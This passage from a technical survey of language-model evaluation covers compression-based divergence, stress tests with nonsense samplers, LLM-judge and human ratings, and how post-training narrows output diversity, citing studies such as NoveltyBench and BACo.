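Both MAUVE and KTD depend on a neural encoder. Franca and Tong propose Jeffreys coding divergence, which uses data compression instead. A compressor works well on text similar to what it has learned from, so the extra space it needs for other text measures how different that text is.

They fit one compressor to 512 human texts and another to 512 generated texts, then test both on new texts from each source. Let $q_P(x)$ and $q_G(x)$ be the probabilities that the human-text and generated-text compressors give to text $x$. The two directions, in bits per byte, are

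$$D_{\text{cov}}=\frac{\sum_{\text{human }x}\log_2\frac{q_P(x)}{q_G(x)}}{\text{bytes of human text}},\qquad D_{\text{fid}}=\frac{\sum_{\text{generated }x}\log_2\frac{q_G(x)}{q_P(x)}}{\text{bytes of generated text}}$$

The final score is the average of two measures. Coverage mismatch approximates the KL divergence from reference to generator, and is high when the generator leaves out things that people write. Fidelity mismatch approximates the divergence from generator to reference, and is high when the generator produces things that people do not write.

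The compressor reads text as a string of bits and predicts each bit from the ones before it. It counts how often 0 and 1 follow each context of up to 20 bits, then combines the predictions from short and long contexts. Suppose the counts are five 0s and three 1s overall, three 0s and one 1 after a 0, and two 0s and one 1 after two 0s. Adding 0.5 to each count gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.70 and 0.63 that another 0 follows two 0s. Weights learned from the data combine these into a single prediction of 0.63. The counts stay fixed during testing so that each compressor doesn't learn from the text it is evaluating.

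Measuring the two directions separately can reveal faults that are not visible in the average. Plaid is balanced, with a coverage mismatch of 0.085 and a fidelity mismatch of 0.075. ELF-M has 0.181 and 0.050, so its text is realistic as measured by the human-text compressor but leaves out much of the variety in human writing. Periodic-400 has a coverage mismatch of 5.94, compared with at most 0.48 for any trained model.

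Twenty bits are 2.5 bytes, less than the word "the". The measure therefore compares spelling and short letter sequences, and does not capture whether a sentence makes sense. It also cannot detect Mirror's copying, because the copy starts hundreds of tokens after the original. Mirror scores 0.479, only slightly worse than the worst of the trained models, which scores 0.456.

### How trained models compare

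Franca and Tong then scored public models on both corpora. They generated 1,024 texts from each model, using its developers' code and recommended settings, except for RePlaid, whose developers supplied the texts. They ranked every generator on six measures of similarity to human text and averaged the ranks. The measures are MAUVE, the compression measure, a Fréchet distance on GPT-2 Large vectors, and comparisons of model gradients, hand-built text features and short character sequences.

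These are some of the results for OpenWebText, in order of average rank among 16 generators, including the four samplers:

| Generator and number of steps | Generative perplexity | MAUVE | Coding divergence | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right baseline, 1,024 | 35.3 | 0.925 | 0.113 | 2.58 |
| RePlaid, 1,024 | 70.6 | 0.871 | 0.136 | 2.83 |
| Plaid, 1,024 | 20.7 | 0.896 | 0.080 | 4.00 |
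| MDLM, 1,024 | 110.5 | 0.827 | 0.117 | 5.08 |
| ELF-M, 64 | 22.0 | 0.862 | 0.115 | 5.67 |
| Duo, 1,024 | 90.8 | 0.609 | 0.140 | 6.00 |
| CoBit-M, 256 | 19.3 | 0.307 | 0.456 | 12.00 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 0.006 | 0.479 | 13.17 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 0.004 | 3.972 | 15.08 |

CoBit-M has the best perplexity of the trained models but the worst average rank. *CoBit* (2026) also reports unigram entropy, because perplexity can improve when a model overuses common tokens. That measure was not enough, because CoBit-M mostly repeats itself across texts. One randomly chosen sample suggests that the model overuses common phrases from the corpus. The sample contains the same block of linked news headlines twice, and part of that block also appears in Phrase bank's output, so it is among the most common phrases in the corpus.

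Two of the six measures fail the test with bad text. The Fréchet distance ranks Mirror and Phrase bank ahead of CoBit-M, and the comparison of character sequences ranks Mirror ahead of two trained models. On LM1B, that comparison puts Mirror third of 13 generators.

The LM1B results also show how much an average rank depends on the choice of measures. RDLM came third by average rank, helped by the best coding divergence, although it had the worst perplexity, a MAUVE of 0.071 and a nearly nonsensical published sample. LangFlow's published samples are much more readable, but its MAUVE was only 0.009. Its samples lack the sentence markers found in the human texts, and this difference in format may have lowered the score, as doubled spaces did in the test by Jiang and colleagues.

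Each result also describes a single operating point. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) measured a CoBit model at several settings and found a best MAUVE of 0.329 at an entropy of 5.48, 0.530 at 5.46 and 0.613 at 5.41. The first score is close to Franca and Tong's 0.307, but the score at the slightly lower entropy of 5.41 is nearly double the first.

Jiang and colleagues tested many of the same models as Franca and Tong but ranked two of them in the opposite order on MAUVE. They report 0.640 for MDLM and 0.855 for Duo, whereas Franca and Tong report 0.827 and 0.609. MDLM's perplexity (42.25) and entropy (5.28) were also much lower in the test by Jiang and colleagues. This pattern would fit the 32-bit rounding error in masked diffusion, but the published details are not enough to establish the cause.

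### When more sampling steps make the match worse

Franca and Tong also varied the number of sampling steps for CoBit-M and ELF-B, a smaller relative of ELF-M. With more steps, the perplexity of both models fell below that of human text, while their distance from human text on the hand-built features grew. CoBit-M's texts became more alike, whereas ELF-B repeated more tokens within each text.

*Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* reports that ELF-B's MAUVE rose from 0.73 at 32 steps to 0.89 at 64. But Jiang and colleagues ran an ELF model for 1,024 steps and got a MAUVE of 0.006, with a perplexity of 7.30 and an entropy of 4.74. Although the studies used different setups, together they suggest that adding steps improves the match to human text at first and later makes it collapse, while the collapsed setting would look better on perplexity alone.

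### Ratings by judges and people

Four language models also compared the OpenWebText samples in pairs, with the sources hidden. They judged each pair in both orders and could choose either text, call both good, or call both bad. Franca and Tong converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

Three of the four judges rated all four nonsense samplers below every trained model. The other judge, MiniMax-M3, called ties in 93% of comparisons and ranked Top-64 third overall. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large NVIDIA model, called the fewest ties, at 22%. It saw only two texts at a time and ranked CoBit-M third of the 12 trained models, even though CoBit-M's output was repetitive.

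Nine people rated the trained models and human text, but not the nonsense samplers, in 300 comparisons of 35-word excerpts. The rank correlation between their ratings and Nemotron's was 0.67 across the 12 models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.9.

The human ratings are also imprecise. Each source took part in fewer than 50 comparisons, which implies a standard error of roughly 50 Elo points, and the trained models' ratings span only 279 points. People rated human text slightly below ELF-M and Plaid, but Nemotron, which was given the full texts, rated it 527 points above Plaid, equivalent to winning about 95% of comparisons. The 35 words that people read were probably too few to show whether a text stays coherent.

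### Why perplexity can still be useful

When Franca and Tong left out the nonsense samplers, generative perplexity's rank correlation with Nemotron's ratings rose from 0.46 across all 16 generators to 0.90 across the 12 trained models. This suggests that perplexity is a reasonable guide to fluency when no generator is exploiting it.

Perplexity also matched the human ratings about as well as the judge, Nemotron, did. Based on the published scores, the rank correlation with the human ratings is 0.66 for perplexity and 0.67 for Nemotron. Most of the disagreement between perplexity and the human ratings comes from one model, CoBit-M. Without it, the correlation is 0.89.

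These results weaken the case for replacing perplexity with a judge, at least for ordinary trained models. The judge's main advantage is that it detects nonsense such as Periodic's output. Neither measure detects a loss of variety across texts, and the trained models with better perplexity tended to produce less varied text, with lower unigram entropy and higher Self-BLEU.

The paper's conclusion also became more moderate. In an earlier abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Franca and Tong called generative perplexity "unsound" and recommended measures of divergence from human text. The October version recommends combining such measures with a judge and two kinds of entropy.

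Other researchers have seen the same weakness in practice. *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) reports that GPT-2's perplexity favoured repetitive sequences, and measures quality with MAUVE instead. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* found that the settings with the lowest perplexity matched human text less well, scoring 0.87 on MAUVE compared with 0.90 to 0.93 at other settings.

### A checklist

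An evaluator can run the following checks before comparing models, using the same software and settings for the bad text as for the models:

1. Build Periodic and Mirror samplers from the reference corpus. Choose $k$ so that their unigram entropy is close to the human value. For Periodic, this entropy is roughly $\ln k$, so a target of 5.48 nats needs about 240 tokens.
2. Add less obvious failures, such as one human passage copied many times, human texts with their paragraphs in the wrong order, and unrelated passages joined together.
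3. Mix some of this text into human text at 5%, 10% and 50%, to find out how much bad text a measure needs before it responds.
4. Change only the format of some human text, for example its spacing or sentence markers. If a score drops sharply, standardise the format of all texts before comparing models.
5. Score everything with every measure, and record which measures catch which failure. One measure does not have to catch them all, but at least one should catch each of them.
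6. Repeat the comparison of trained models at several step counts, since a model can match human text well at one and badly at another.
7. Read a few randomly chosen samples from every model, including several from the same model side by side.

A measure that ranks nonsense last may still be unable to distinguish between two good models. The less obvious failures and the mixtures test this ability better than Periodic, which even a crude measure of text similarity can detect.

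## Comparing base models with chat-tuned models

Most people use language models through chatbots. Developers make the models for these chatbots by training a base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a stage called post-training. Comparing quality-diversity frontiers before and after this stage can show whether post-training moves the model along its existing frontier, trading diversity for quality, or gives it a better frontier.

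### Why post-training raises quality and narrows output

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary likelihood training on example answers. These examples are better written than average web text and more similar to each other. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

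A reward for single answers has the same weakness as any average quality score, since a model can maximise it by repeating its best answer. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, explain that developers limit this effect by penalising KL divergence from the base model. If $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training maximises

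$$\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_{\text{base}})$$

Setting the derivatives to zero, as in the derivation of whole-text temperature, gives the best distribution:

$$Q(x)\propto Q_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the wide generator from the five-output example is the base model, and the reward is the raters' score (4.5 for A, 4.2 for B, C and D, and 1 for the nonsense text X).

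| Model | A | B, C and D | X | Average rating | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 3.97 | 1.54 |
| Tuned, $\beta=1$ | 0.401 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 4.31 | 1.34 |
| Tuned, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.000 | 4.47 | 0.40 |

Light tuning gives a better quality-diversity curve than the base model's. At a temperature of 0.4, the base model has similar entropy to the lightly tuned model, but its average rating is only 4.24. Lowering the temperature makes X rarer only because X was already unlikely, whereas tuning makes it rarer because its reward is low. Strong tuning mostly raises quality by reducing variety, and the result is almost the same as running the base model at a temperature of 0.08. The strongly tuned model writes A nine times out of ten, although raters preferred A by only 0.3 points.

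Human preferences may add to the narrowing. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) predicts that DPO reduces diversity because preference data has a typicality bias, meaning that raters tend to favour familiar text.

Post-training also makes the human corpus a less obvious target. A base model learns to imitate web text, so matching it closely is a reasonable goal, but a chat model should write more clearly and accurately than the average web page, so differing from web text may be an improvement. Researchers have therefore also compared chat models with people answering the same prompts, or counted only answers that meet a minimum standard.

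### First results with precision and recall

In 2024, Le Bronnec and colleagues used nearest-neighbour precision and recall to compare base and chat models. They gave each model the first ten words of a web text and collected 4,000 continuations. The models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, two Pythia base models, and Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama 2. Chat models had higher precision and lower recall than their base versions. MAUVE did not clearly separate the two groups.

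The paper plots the web text scores and gives exact figures for a second test, in which chat models followed 50 creative writing instructions. This test had no human reference, so the researchers used the output of Llama 2 70B Chat instead:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.93 | 0.96 |

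Nearly everything Mistral wrote was similar to something the large Llama model wrote, but about a sixth of the Llama model's texts were unlike any of Mistral's. Mistral's recall had a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, so the difference between its recall and Llama 2 7B Chat's could be due to chance.

Each model ran only at its default settings. Llama 2 used a temperature of 0.6 and Pythia used 1, so comparisons between families partly reflect the settings. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 shared the same settings, but with only one data point for each, we can't tell whether the base model would have matched the chat model's precision at a lower temperature.

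When the models wrote short biographies, adding example biographies to the prompt raised precision for base and chat models, and recall for chat models only, until both scores levelled off. With a single example, Mistral Instruct repeatedly wrote about Marie Curie.

### Counting different answers to one prompt

Le Bronnec and colleagues found higher recall in larger models. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) found that larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family. These results are compatible because the web text test measured recall across thousands of different prompts, while *NoveltyBench* samples the same prompt repeatedly. A large model may cover more subjects across many prompts and still give the same answer to every request for a joke.

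*NoveltyBench* has 1,100 prompts with many reasonable answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. The researchers drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models at temperature 1. A trained classifier grouped answers that would be equally useful to someone who had already seen one of them. The classifier matched human labels on 79% of test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix, so small differences between models mean little.

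The benchmark also combines quality and variety in one utility score:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{1-p}{1-p^{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p^{\,i-1}u_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, and $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier one. The patience $p$, set to 0.8, is the probability that a user asks for another answer. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24.

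| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers, but its low utility shows that many were poor. The ranking depends on patience, which works like the weight $\lambda$ on entropy. Among the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, larger ones had higher utility at zero patience, where only the first answer counts, but their utility fell faster as patience rose.

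Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. They all worked or studied at one university, so a broader group's answers would probably have varied more. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### How similar is too similar?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) used embeddings to measure the similarity between 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between one model's answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. By comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

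Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will be much more similar than answers to unrelated requests. From the original data, they selected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

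The critics also checked the best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 label the comparison in each. Both the new and the original answers were highly concentrated, but on one idea instead of two. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. A weaver appeared in 13.6% of the new answers, and the rest used many other comparisons.

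Neither study has human answers to the same requests. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

### Diversity among acceptable answers

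Counting every different answer would treat errors as diversity. Shypula and colleagues therefore measured diversity only among outputs that met a quality standard. They gave models 108 tasks, each asking for any program that accepts a given kind of input. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different only if their results differed, so renaming variables or rearranging code did not increase measured diversity.

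Preference-tuned models often scored lower than other models on ordinary diversity measures but higher on this one. Their valid programs were less varied, but they wrote many more of them. Suppose a base model writes three valid programs, all different, out of ten, while a tuned model writes nine valid programs of five kinds. The tuned model repeats itself more but produces five distinct valid programs instead of three. Preference-tuned models had the same advantage in creative writing, where a language model judged quality and similarity.

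As printed in the paper, the pairwise score for programs gives full credit to any pair with one valid and one invalid program. A model that wrote the same valid program half the time and failed otherwise would score about 0.5, while one that always wrote that program would score zero. The formula for stories avoids this problem by multiplying the quality scores of the two stories.

### Which stage of training removes variety

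Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss through the stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released three lines of models from the same base. Think models reason step by step before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models skip fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average embedding distance between final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

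| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same three kinds of training but lost variety at different stages, so the training method alone does not determine the loss. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the difference. The Think examples came from only two other models, while the Instruct examples came from more sources. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and restored some of the variety already lost.

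A different diversity measure could have reversed the conclusion. In story writing, the Think model's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a length-adjusted version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The tuned model's stories were more similar to each other, even though their wording was more varied. The Vendi Score also fell, from 6.9 effective stories to about 2.6. But a judge preferred the tuned model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the loss of diversity came with a large gain in quality.

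Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. On simple Python problems, only 38% of the fall in diversity remained when the researchers counted only correct programs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained.

All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1, so the study compares only one point on each model's quality-diversity frontier. According to its abstract, changes at sampling time alone cannot solve the loss of variety. The direct evidence is narrower, because the main intervention was to stop Think models from reasoning before they answered, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks without restoring variety.

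### Combining the two models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) traced whole quality-diversity curves in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. In a preliminary test at default settings, they drew ten answers per prompt from the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. The base model gave more different answers (8.13 versus 2.58), but the chat model had a higher average reward (7.62 versus 1.28), so neither point dominates the other.

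BACo uses a base model and a chat-tuned model together to write a single text. In its best version, the chat model writes the next token if the chat model's most likely token is punctuation or formatting. For other tokens, the base model writes if its most likely token has a probability below a threshold, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. The chat model writes the rest. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text, so varying it traces a curve of quality against diversity.

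Wang and colleagues compared methods on 22 plots, pairing each of 11 diversity measures with each of two quality measures. They summarised the plots by *coverage*, the area under a method's curve, and *dominance*, the share of the best combined frontier from all methods that a method contributes. Dominance usually means instead that one curve is better than another at every level.

| Method | Coverage | Dominance, all measures | Dominance, measures of meaning |
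|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Chat model | 0.186 | 39.0% | 29.2% |
| Nudging (an earlier way to combine the models) | 0.261 | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| BACo | 0.403 | 32.7% | 40.5% |

BACo has by far the largest coverage, but the chat model has higher overall dominance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the chat model's high-temperature samples, which are long and low in quality but score well on word-based diversity. Dominance alone is therefore a poor basis for comparing the models. When diversity is measured by meaning, BACo leads on both coverage and dominance.

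The table reports the best BACo version, so selection gives it some advantage, but human ratings support the result. Four expert raters compared BACo with the chat model at nearly equal reward scores. On *NoveltyBench* prompts, they judged BACo's answers more varied in 79% of comparisons and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the chat model's. BACo appears to improve the quality-diversity curve. The base model seems essential, because using the same method to combine two chat models gave almost no coverage.

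### Prompts and training objectives

Prompting can also increase variety, and it is easier than running two models. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested three alternatives to repeated sampling on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Paraphrasing the request or telling the model to be original increased variety only slightly. Asking for a different answer while keeping the earlier ones in the conversation brought all three models roughly to the human level of variety. GPT-4o and Gemini also exceeded the human utility score, so the extra variety did not depend on poor answers.

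This helps one person who wants several ideas, but not a thousand people who each ask once, because every conversation still starts with the model's most likely answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor request. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This raised effective rank, a measure of how many directions the embeddings vary in, from 17.4 to 28.9 within each model. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The researchers did not measure quality, so it is unclear from this test whether the new prompts improved the curve.

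Training for diversity can slightly improve the trade-off between quality and diversity. Verine and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on instructions and then on simple Python problems, using either the ordinary objective or c-Div, which emphasises text that the model predicts poorly. Both resulting models were weak at programming. At its most varied setting, the ordinary model solved 6.7% of problems at the first attempt and another 49% within 100 attempts. The c-Div model, at a temperature of 0.8, solved 8.7% at the first attempt and another 49% within 100.

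### One attempt and many attempts

When a program can check the answers, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt measures quality, while the share it solves at least once in many attempts also rewards variety, because repeating a wrong answer doesn't help. Suppose a narrow model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while a varied model has an independent 5% chance of solving any problem at each attempt. The narrow model solves 50% of the problems however many attempts it gets. The varied model is expected to solve only 5% with one attempt, but about 51% with 14.

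| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Varied model | 5% | 40% | 56% | 99% |

The curves cross at about 14 attempts. A similar crossing led to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning (RL) narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues in which base models did better than RL-trained ones when both had many attempts. On this view, RL makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve but removes some rarer solutions.

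The Olmo 3 results support the first half of this view. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the base model was right in 56% of attempts and the Think model in 93%, but all the models solved 94% to 97% of problems within 16 attempts. The results cannot settle the second half because so few problems remained unsolved. RL slightly increased average diversity in the Think line, but in the Instruct line it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

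Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds can also exaggerate what a model can do. If a faulty method produces the right answer 1% of the time, 100 attempts will include at least one right answer 63% of the time. A fair test would use problems that are hard even with many attempts and check the reasoning as well as the answer. It would also try several temperatures for each model, because the best temperature for one attempt is usually too low for 100.

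### When the provider fixes the settings

When a provider does not allow changes to the temperature, an evaluator can still vary:

- the wording of the request, using a list of phrasings chosen in advance
- the number of examples in the prompt
- whether the model sees its earlier answers
- the size or version of the model, with each version plotted as a separate model.

Every model should get the same prompts, and raters should judge each answer against the original request. Otherwise, a prompt that asks for startling imagery could appear to improve quality by changing the task. The points for different phrasings also do not form a smooth curve, so interpolating between them has no clear meaning.

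Some interfaces also hide token probabilities, which rules out direct estimates of joint entropy, HUSE, and the version of BACo that uses the base model's uncertainty. Counts of distinct answers, embedding measures, precision and recall, and MAUVE need only the texts. Other versions of BACo choose between models by word type and do not need probabilities, but they still need a base model and control over each token, which commercial chatbots do not usually offer.

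Providers of chatbot applications can insert their own instructions or rewrite a user's prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues suggest as a way to increase variety without any effort by users. A provider could therefore change an application's measured diversity without changing the model, so an evaluator should record the date, the model version and whether the samples came from the application or the API.
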